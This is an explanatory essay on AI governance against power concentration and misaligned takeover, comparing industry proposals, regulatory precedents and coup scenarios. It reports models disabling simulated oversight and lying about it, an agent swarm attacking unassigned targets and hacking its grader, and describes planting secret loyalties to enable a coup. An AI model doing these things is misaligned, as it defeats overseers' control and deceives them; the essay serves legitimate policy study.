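# Can AI governance lower the risks of extreme power concentration and AI takeover?

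## The two dangers and what governance would have to do

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions, agreements, company rules and technical measures that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it deals with everyday matters such as privacy, copyright and biased hiring software. A smaller part deals with two outcomes that a society might be unable to undo. In extreme power concentration, a small group of people uses AI to gain lasting control over most important decisions, without effective checks. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend and gain control that people cannot take back. Neither has happened, and nobody can reliably estimate how likely either is.

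### Extreme power concentration

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, start from the sociologist Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get one's way even when others resist. Under their definition, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Rose Hadshar's article *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a stricter standard, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. By that standard, even a coup in the most powerful country would be only a step towards extreme concentration, since no single government makes all those decisions today.

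Ordinary market dominance falls well short of extreme power concentration. The AI industry is concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that NVIDIA had 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. In a working paper, the economist Korinek finds economies of scale and scope that may concentrate the industry further. But a dominant firm still answers to courts and tax authorities, and it needs staff who can quit and customers who can leave. Even Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in the equivalent of only about 0.6% of world output, by 80,000 Hours' figures. Dominance matters here mainly as a possible route to extreme power, because a firm that controlled the only supply of very capable AI might no longer need its staff or its customers' goodwill.

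### Misaligned takeover

The usual technical term for AI takeover is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, uses it for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must be inclined to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Some experts think this will never happen, either because AI systems will not develop the capabilities or because monitoring will catch the behaviour in time. Others think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible.

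Loss of control can also happen passively, when people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both the passive and active forms in its definition. Misaligned takeover is the active form, and it would presumably be easier in a society that already depended on AI for most decisions.

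In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: domination (AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people), incapacitation (people can no longer build decent lives for themselves) and disenfranchisement (humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops). Most worries about takeover centre on disenfranchisement, which could in principle coexist with material comfort. Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. Since that guess is partly based on people taking precautions, it is not an argument against them.

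Accidents are a separate problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by what the system knows, in a deliberately loose sense of "know". An AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. Giving overseers confident answers that the system has the information to recognise as wrong is misalignment. Testing and staged release work well against mistakes because the system isn't trying to get past the tests, whereas a misaligned system might behave well under test and differently afterwards. Even a terrible accident also normally leaves people in charge of the response. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that evidence that AI could cause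 severe disruption does not show that the damage would be permanent, and that anyone who claims permanence has to explain why intervention and recovery would also fail.

### What the dangers share and where they part

Seizing and holding power has always required the cooperation of many people. Heads of state have relied on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. Stead and Hobbs point out that ordinary people have had leverage too, because rulers needed them as workers, customers and soldiers. Any large undertaking has also required many people. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 at its peak.

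AI that can do this work removes the need to ask people to do it. This makes an AI-enabled coup conceivable, in which someone illegitimately seizes state power by using AI for work that once required many human supporters. A takeover by AI systems also becomes conceivable, since systems that already ran much of the economy and the armed forces would need few human followers. AI would also help either kind of regime last. Workers could not exert pressure by striking if nobody needed their labor, and, as 80,000 Hours notes, a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death.

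The two dangers differ in who ends up in control and whether the AI obeys. A small group that wants to rule through AI needs systems that reliably follow its instructions, whereas an AI takeover happens because the systems don't do what people tell them. Making AI more obedient therefore reduces the risk of takeover but may make it easier for a small group to rule through it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques, which aim to make AI pursue the goals people intend, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle some approaches need not.

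The two dangers overlap. Someone might build a secret loyalty into a model, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. For everyone else, such a model is as untrustworthy as a misaligned one, and an audit good enough to find hidden goals might expose either.

### Where governance could act

Sienicki and Sienicki express the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

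G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula is shorthand. A widening gap does not prove danger, because existing safeguards may have spare capacity. The formula does show that governance can work on both terms, by slowing the growth of capability or speeding up the growth of control. In practice, governance could act at five points.

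- Whether anyone builds a dangerous system. Governments could require licences, agree on limits with each other, or set a training compute threshold, a number of computing operations used in training above which a rule applies to a model. A system that does not exist can serve neither a dictator nor itself, so this point covers both dangers, but it is also where the cost is highest. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the extreme case: AI from 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, yet "build nothing better than 2010" is no use as a proposal because too many people want something better. Compute thresholds leak, too. Developers can now raise a model's performance by spending more computing power when it runs, which a count of training operations misses.

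- How developers train and secure it. Shah and colleagues want better human and AI oversight during training, and tight limits on how many people can reach a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on their own authority. Tight security guards against thieves, and also against an insider who wants to plant a secret loyalty.

- Who may use it. Shah and colleagues would restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted users. 80,000 Hours, worried about a few people holding the best AI, recommends sharing it widely where that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies such as Congress and independent auditors. A rule that locks a powerful model inside one company keeps it from terrorists and leaves that company's executives with an advantage over everybody else.

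- Whether anyone notices misuse or misalignment. Tests, monitoring, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers all belong here. The weak spot is that developers know far more than outsiders do, and that models now regularly recognise test prompts as tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

- Whether anyone can stop it. For misaligned systems, Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring, so that a failure in training need not become a disaster. Stopping a group of people depends on others who hold power independently: judges, legislators, company boards, officers who can refuse an order. Such checks have to be hard to remove, because a leader bent on power will try to remove them.

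### What it means to lower the risk materially

Lowering a risk materially means cutting it enough to change a decision about it, even if much of the risk remains. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures in a row: developers build a dangerous system, nobody notices the danger, and nobody manages to stop it. Suppose also that each failure has a 50% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates.

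0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5%

Now suppose that better inspection cuts the chance of nobody noticing to 30%.

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5%

The risk has fallen from one in eight to about one in thirteen, a cut of two-fifths, even though inspection still fails almost a third of the time and the other two safeguards are no better than they were. This is the main reason to think that imperfect governance could help a good deal. But the reduction applies only to this one path, and Sienicki and Sienicki caution that little can be concluded about overall risk from blocking a step on one path until someone has examined the others.

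The calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail for separate reasons. Dung and Mai show how much this matters with an example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards will fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same conditions, they will all fail together 10% of the time, and having ten is no safer than having one.

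Racing is the most likely shared cause. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and governments face a similar choice when they fear falling behind another country. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes racing as an amplifier that makes every category of AI risk more likely and more severe. Racing does not break every safeguard, but it can make safeguards fail by leaving them unused. Dung and Mai argue only that competitors have a reason to go without safety when it reduces performance.

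Put a race into the example. Say there is a 20% chance of an all-out race, in which all three safeguards fail. For each safeguard still to fail half the time overall, it must fail 37.5% of the time when there is no race (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5). The risk of catastrophe is then:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.375 × 0.375 ≈ 0.242, or 24.2%

That is almost double the original figure, even though each safeguard alone is as reliable as before. If inspection improves again, so that it fails 30% of the time overall, it still fails during a race. All the improvement comes in the calmer case, where its failure rate drops to 12.5%.

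0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.125 × 0.375 ≈ 0.214, or 21.4%

The improvement that cut the risk by two-fifths now cuts it by about an eighth. Halving the chance of a race instead, with all three safeguards unchanged, would lower the risk to 14.7%.

It is uncertain how far real safeguards share the same weaknesses. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general conditions under which they could fail. The techniques that reduce performance least, including the standard practice of training on human feedback, share almost all of these conditions. Those with the fewest weaknesses reduce performance the most, so a race would put the most pressure on developers to drop them. The analysis is exploratory and leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which might well fail under different conditions.

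### AI in December 2026, and four positions

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, could not yet operate for long without help. As of December 2026, however, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, working alone or in large teams. They write most of the code at the leading frontier companies, those developing AI at or near the highest current level, and do a growing share of the research. These companies also have stronger models that they have not released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes laboratory tests in which models, told to achieve a goal at all costs, disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research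 Priorities*, published in August, describes the evidence as being about component capabilities, not as showing that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

People draw four broad conclusions about governance from this situation. The first is that regulated development, with enforceable rules and outside checks, can make the risks small. The second is that governance should mainly keep control of AI widely distributed, so that no company, government or AI system can overpower the rest. The third is that only an international halt or a long slowdown would be enough, because nobody yet knows how to make much more capable systems safe. The fourth is that governance will fail or do harm, because rules come too late, because the regulated firms end up writing them, or because they give governments the concentrated power they were supposed to prevent.

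## The case that regulated development can make the risks small

Supporters of regulated development think the danger from AI depends mostly on how people build and govern it, so careful development under enforceable law could make the risks small without a halt. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier AI company Anthropic, gives the fullest statement of this view in four essays published in 2026. He has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since a halt would stop Anthropic's main business. His argument therefore needs careful checking, but his interest doesn't make it wrong.

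In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that people's choices affect the odds of an AI disaster, so building AI is not like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice". A developer's safeguards, and how well it tests them, determine whether someone can use its model to make a biological weapon. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what is going on inside it, and whether anyone holds it back when something looks wrong. Good AI systems would also help defend against bad ones. Amodei concludes that the risks can never be zero but that "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

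Nearly everyone, including people who want a halt, agrees that choices affect the risk. The dispute is over whether they can make it "very small". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts that they can rather than arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. But experience with current models can't settle whether the same diligence would be enough for systems far more capable than people.

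Amodei argues that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits would be very large, and it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he also criticises "doomerism", meaning the belief that catastrophe is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk.

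### The race to the top

Competition often pushes companies to cut corners. Amodei thinks it can also spread good practice, and calls this a "race to the top."

1. A company adopts a safety practice, shows that a successful business can afford it, and publishes the method so that others can copy it.
2. The practice attracts skilled people who care about safety, and sometimes customers and good press.
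3. New recruits tell the companies they turned down why they went elsewhere. Amodei asks them to do this.
4. Rivals that don't want to lose the next candidate take up the practice.
5. The company also publishes detailed analyses of the risks, which help the public and governments to oversee the whole industry.

If all this works, a careful company reduces the risk from its rivals' models as well as from its own. Amodei reports that once a few job candidates have named a practice, other companies become much more interested in it "almost without fail". But he is describing his own strategy, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. The mechanism probably works best for practices that burden a company little relative to the recruits they attract. Delaying a model by several months is a harder case, because a rival may gain more by not copying the delay.

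A company that leads the field can set a stronger example, but it also makes the field move faster, as Amodei admits. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as pursuing a "race to the top" on safety, and that its rivals respond to both. If even Anthropic's safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, its example isn't worth the added speed. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for leading. He defends the strategy by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but Mowshowitz thinks its record is mixed.

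### From disclosure to a speed limit

Amodei does not think good examples are enough on their own, and has quickly come to ask more of governments. Through 2025, Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, so more detailed rules might have missed them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei says Anthropic had met this problem in its own voluntary policy, where requirements that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort.

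By then, Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough to justify binding rules, citing the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. In the essay, he proposed a system like the one the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs for aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would exempt small firms. According to Quartz (2026), it covers only models that were trained with more than 10^25 operations and whose developers earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

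In September, Amodei went further and called for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) explains that slowing down had seemed pointless in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. It argues that current models are far more informative, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei gave two reasons for urgency. AI was starting to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe.

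The September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to that of an employee. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else, and has begun working with such evaluators.
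- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements of this kind are legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

In November, Amodei turned to what a US law should contain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports five principles:

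- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use, through a defined process that guards against arbitrary decisions.
- Every frontier company must accept embedded evaluators.
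- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Amodei suggests a waiting period, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones.
- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supports the idea but calls for a longer period, because the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that the proposed one would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Industry-wide pacing is the least settled of the five. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap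 the computing power that companies use for AI research.

These principles mostly address misaligned takeover and misuse. Amodei's main proposals on extreme power concentration are in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A fully automated drone army might carry out an unlawful order that human soldiers may refuse, so Amodei would make autonomous weapons answerable to courts and legislatures, perhaps by giving judges an off switch, and would ban their use inside the country. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's own. Amodei also worries about companies, and wants them to have more separation of powers than is usual in business. At Anthropic, an independent body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to hold the company to its mission. These ideas are less developed than the testing regime, and the November law would not by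 itself stop a government from misusing a model that had passed every test.

### How the Altman and Hassabis plans differ

The heads of the other two best-known frontier companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, also published plans in mid-2026. All three chief executives want outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to take the lead, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out. They disagree about how much power the government should have.

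OpenAI set out its domestic plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests models by agreement with companies, would evaluate the most capable models before release, and this would become mandatory once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could only recommend changes, and the company would decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then proposed an international forum in the *Financial Times*. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards, analyse risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Altman's examples of international bodies include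 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes.

Hassabis prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that industry provide most of the money and that the board include independent experts. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, developers could release a model in the United States only if it passed them. Hassabis wanted most of the board to be independent and hoped the body would be running by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

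| | Amodei | OpenAI and Altman | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main precedent | FAA | IAEA, for the international forum | FINRA |
| Who tests | A government agency or licensed private organisations | CAISI | An industry-funded standards body, working with federal agencies |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, from the start | No | Not at first, but passing could become compulsory |
| Means of slowing progress | Waiting periods and limits on the industry's pace | Shared safety standards for when to slow or stop | A slowdown that the standards body coordinates |

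In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by OpenAI's head of global affairs, added the idea of shared standards for slowing or stopping AI development (Lehane, 2026). Lehane wants governments to establish these standards but leaves open who could enforce them. The companies also differ over state law. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same frontier risks, while Amodei would mostly let states go further and would keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules.

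The power to block a release would make the testing much harder to ignore. Under OpenAI's plan, a company could publish a worrying result, explain its response and release the model anyway. An analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, adds that because of the deadline, the evaluation would bind companies only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. If Congress overrode state laws before the federal tests worked, there might be no working rules for a time. Hassabis's plan could start sooner because it begins voluntarily, but its early success would depend on the companies it is supposed to check.

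### Support beyond the chief executives

Some employees of frontier AI companies hold a similar view. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed a statement calling for more control over the pace of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories think AI could make the future dramatically better, and they want the option to gain more time. Signing does not commit them to Amodei's belief that the risks can become very small.

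In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Leicht (2026) thinks a pause would be a blunder because progress might later resume in worse conditions. Leicht thinks pacing would be better because governments could let development speed up when safeguards are good and slow it down when they are not. But Leicht warns that nobody has worked out how to do this in practice, and that unprepared policymakers may adopt a badly designed version. SiliconANGLE reports that analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, also urged the G7 governments to accept the industry's offer of help with standards only if the resulting agreement is enforceable.

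### Precedents in aviation and banking

Amodei's plans model their testing on aviation and their embedded evaluators on banking. Both industries are dangerous when badly run, and they grew large under close supervision.

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States applies to the FAA for a type certificate. The agency and the manufacturer settle which safety standards apply, and the manufacturer shows through analysis, ground tests and test flights that the design meets them. For example, it must show that a system failure that would prevent safe flight and landing is extremely improbable, which in practice means about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA also approves the factory and each finished aircraft. Once the aircraft is in service, airlines report defects, independent investigators study crashes, and the agency can order repairs or ground every aircraft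 of that type.

The larger US passenger airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without an accident that killed more than one person. Certification is only part of the reason, along with pilot training, air traffic control and crash investigation. Certification has also failed. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and had not properly understood a new flight control system. But regulators could still ground the aircraft, for twenty months in the United States, and require Boeing to correct the design.

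Each of the largest US banks has a team of government examiners who work on it all year, often from offices inside the bank. They read internal reports, question managers and test controls. They also rate the bank on factors such as capital, loan quality and ability to meet withdrawals. When they find a problem, they usually demand a correction in private, and their agency can follow up with formal orders and fines.

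These examiners' effect is harder to measure, because more troubled banks get more attention. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district receive extra supervision, so the economists Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared them with banks of similar size that were not among the largest in their own districts. The more closely supervised banks had less risky loans and were less volatile, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. Access alone is not enough, though. Resident examiners did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time, and depositors then withdrew about $42 billion in a day.

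AI lacks several conditions that helped regulation work in aviation and banking. Aviation standards draw on decades of crash investigations, but no AI takeover has happened, and people might not be able to learn from one. Aviation and banking also have agreed measures, such as failure rates and capital ratios. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop these later with the companies it will assess. Models can also often recognise a test and may behave differently because of it, which aircraft don't do.

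The AI review that Hassabis proposes would also be much faster than aircraft certification. It would take up to 30 days, with tests that change perhaps every quarter. Certifying the 737 MAX took about five years, even though it was a revision of an existing design. A frontier model can also do harm before release, for instance by attacking other computers during training. Certification at the point of sale would come too late to prevent that, which is a good reason to extend the rules to training and internal use, as Amodei did in November.

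Some of Amodei's proposals would help create the missing conditions. Incident reports would build a record of failures, and waiting periods would slow changes to models. Governments can pay for research into measuring loss of control, but they can't ensure that it succeeds by a given date. The precedents are therefore good evidence that outside supervision can improve safety in a complex industry, but much weaker evidence that it could make takeover risk very small. They are even weaker evidence that it could do the same for the risk of power concentration, because aircraft manufacturers and banks have never had a product that could replace most of the people a government depends on. Amodei accepts that aviation-style rules may eventually be too weak, because the most powerful systems could come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

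### When one company's restraint is not enough

Racing is the greatest threat to this case, because a careful leading company can't make other companies careful. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei calls even Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

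A simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose there are five frontier companies, and each has a 95% chance of avoiding a dangerous shortcut in a given year, independently of the others. The numbers are illustrative. The chance that at least one takes a dangerous shortcut is:

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.226, or 22.6%

If the leader becomes perfectly safe and nobody else changes, the figure falls only to 18.5% (1 − 0.95^4). If the leader's example also raises the other four companies to 97%, as the race to the top is supposed to do, it falls to 11.5%. But if the leader's progress frightens the other four into taking more risks, and each drops to 90%, it rises to 34.4%. A law that brought all five to 99% would reduce it to 4.9%.

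Amodei's reply is to rely on law where the example of safer companies fails. He writes that the rules must bind every company, because one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk even if most operate safely. This is a good answer to domestic competition, provided that governments pass such laws and can tell whether companies obey them. A company that delays a model for safety would also no longer lose ground to a rival that would have skipped the work. But the argument then depends much more on legislation than on the race to the top, which would mainly help by showing legislators that the safety practices are workable.

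A US law does not bind China, so Amodei, according to Stanton, would protect the American lead while slowing down at home. The United States would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres, guard model weights and research secrets, and crack down on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). A larger lead would leave more time for safety work. Lifland doubts that it would leave enough, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. Amodei does want to coordinate with China on safety, but the November essay contains little about this. Regulation at home and tight export controls might provide enough time if the safety work needs only another year or two, but if it needs a decade, most of it would remain undone even with a well-enforced American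 law.

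## The case for keeping control of AI spread among many hands

Amodei's rules would require tests of how a frontier model behaves, but the wrong person can still control a model that passes every test. Supporters of distributed control therefore judge a rule partly by who ends up controlling the most capable AI.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, an AI strategy research institute. They treat an AI-enabled coup as a separate danger from misaligned takeover, because it could happen even if developers learned to align AI perfectly. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier companies. The danger would arise only once AI surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. They believe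 specific measures could reduce the risk "to very low levels" if work on them starts well before then.

### How AI could make a coup easier

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain ordinary military coups. Soldiers dread fighting their own side, so most will back whoever they expect to win. Plotters mainly need to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, for example by capturing the radio stations and announcing that the generals agree. A tenth of the army can be enough if the rest does nothing. Military coups almost never succeed in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Elected leaders have had more success with executive coups, removing the checks on their power one at a time, as in Venezuela. But they still need officials,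 judges and police to cooperate. Forethought describes three ways advanced AI could change this.

A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Forethought imagines an army that buys combat robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Some of the robots would then carry out illegal orders. A president could present this as normal military obedience, and Davidson thinks current US law might allow it.

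Secret loyalties would suit someone without that authority, such as a company's chief executive. Planting one in a well-known model today would be very hard, because it would take a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably notice. If AI did the research, an executive could order it to plant the loyalty, and each generation of models could then pass it on to the next. Davidson still thinks this route is technically harder than a president's. Someone might keep a copy of the model and expose the loyalty five years later with a new test. Armies are also likely to use hundreds of different AI systems, many checked by contractors, and controlling them all through one model might be impossible.

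The third possibility is that a few people have exclusive access to the strongest systems. Rising costs or a government takeover could leave only one or two frontier developers. Senior people there could demand unrestricted use of the best models while AI replaced the staff who once shared that access. They might use those models to hack an automated army, or to design and build their own weapons with no human workers who could report them.

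Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned that someone would have to attempt something egregious and succeed, and he gave each step a chance of perhaps 40%. Those figures multiply to 16% rather than 10%, and he added that the true answer might be higher because there are several routes to a coup. The estimate is useful mainly as a sign of how seriously he takes the danger, since he gives roughly the same odds to a takeover by misaligned AI.

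### One coup from start to finish

Forethought combines the three mechanisms in a fictional story about Nathan Reeves, the head of a US government AI project. The table lists each step in the story with measures that could stop it.

| What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| In 2030, the government merges frontier AI development and computing power into one project and gives Reeves very broad authority. | The government keeps several independent projects, or gives legislators, courts and other officials real power over the single one. |
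| Reeves replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. | Separate human teams keep control of each stage of development. Employees can safely warn outsiders. |
| Reeves fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons. An AI adviser that nobody else can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. | Staff, auditors and legislators have equally capable advisers, and can see how Reeves uses his. |
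| The AI workforce builds the loyalty into each new generation. | The models refuse to insert it. Several people review all code, and nobody can alter a model alone. |
| Outside testers find nothing, because the project's AI is far ahead of theirs. | Auditors can examine the training data and code, and have help from a rival project's AI. |
| The army deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that all share the loyalty. | The army uses AI from several independent developers. |
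| The president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. | Nobody can command that many weapons alone. Officers have off switches that work whatever the AI does. |

Much of the story depends on the first step. If a second project had AI of similar ability, the auditors would have better tools and the army would have another supplier. A single decision to centralise could weaken several safeguards at once, as racing can. Any warning would also probably have to come early, because most of the people who might have raised the alarm are gone after the second step. Forethought wrote the story to illustrate its argument, so it shows that the mechanisms fit together but not that such a coup is likely.

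### What the measures require

Several of these measures depend on which requests a model will carry out. Developers describe how a model should behave in documents called model specs or constitutions, and train the model to follow them. Forethought wants these documents to tell models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone get around a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty into a model. The rule against helping to insert secret loyalties has to be explicit because inserting one may not be illegal.

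Anthropic has since adopted a rule of this kind. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company tells them never to help any person or group seize extreme power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A model should act like a soldier or official who refuses to take part in a coup. To judge legitimacy, it should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks, and whether the people seeking it are acting openly. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models the company trains do not fully fit it.

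There is some evidence that such a document can shape behaviour under pressure. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, had Claude write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on its constitution. They used these to train small add-ons for other companies' models, the largest of which had 8 billion parameters. In their main tests, on a model half that size, the best add-ons raised the model's success rate in resisting manipulation over several turns of conversation by about 30 percentage points, although the training material contained no harmful requests. The model also refused harmless requests more often, by 10 to 18 points. But the experiment tested attacks by users, so it provides little evidence about an executive who can retrain the model to remove the rule.

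Telling a model to obey the law also leaves hard cases, such as a constitutional crisis in which the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is. If models follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, that person gains enormous power, and if they defer to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Davidson suggests that a model could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, worries that AI might enforce the law too well, since the United States began with an illegal rebellion. Davidson accepts the point and adds that a country that automates its army will settle such questions in advance, even if nobody has thought about them.

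A written rule is no protection if an insider has secretly trained the model to break it. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to look for secret loyalties. They would have access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the code and records behind them. Auditors may not be able to find a well-hidden goal, so developers also need security that makes one harder to plant. Developers could divide the work among several teams, and store a digital fingerprint of each finished model to reveal any later tampering. Davidson would also keep the people who shape a model's behaviour away from the code for the loyalty tests, because they could otherwise train the model to pass.

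These precautions have to work against the chief executive, who can normally overrule the security staff. They also slow research down. Researchers routinely retrain models, and Forethought says more research is needed on how to stop someone from misusing that freedom.

Sharing the strongest systems would make exclusive access less likely, but the right amount of sharing depends on what a system can do. Forethought proposes making strategic advice widely available, giving hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems, and letting staff and auditors use the AI that does AI research. It would have several government bodies oversee military capabilities rather than spread them widely. Recipients also need enough computing power to use what they get. Anthropic gave defenders early access in 2026, when it let selected companies use Claude Mythos Preview to repair weaknesses in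 important software. But Anthropic chose the companies itself, so one firm decided who could use the model for defense. Wider sharing would reduce that power, though it could also make misuse easier.

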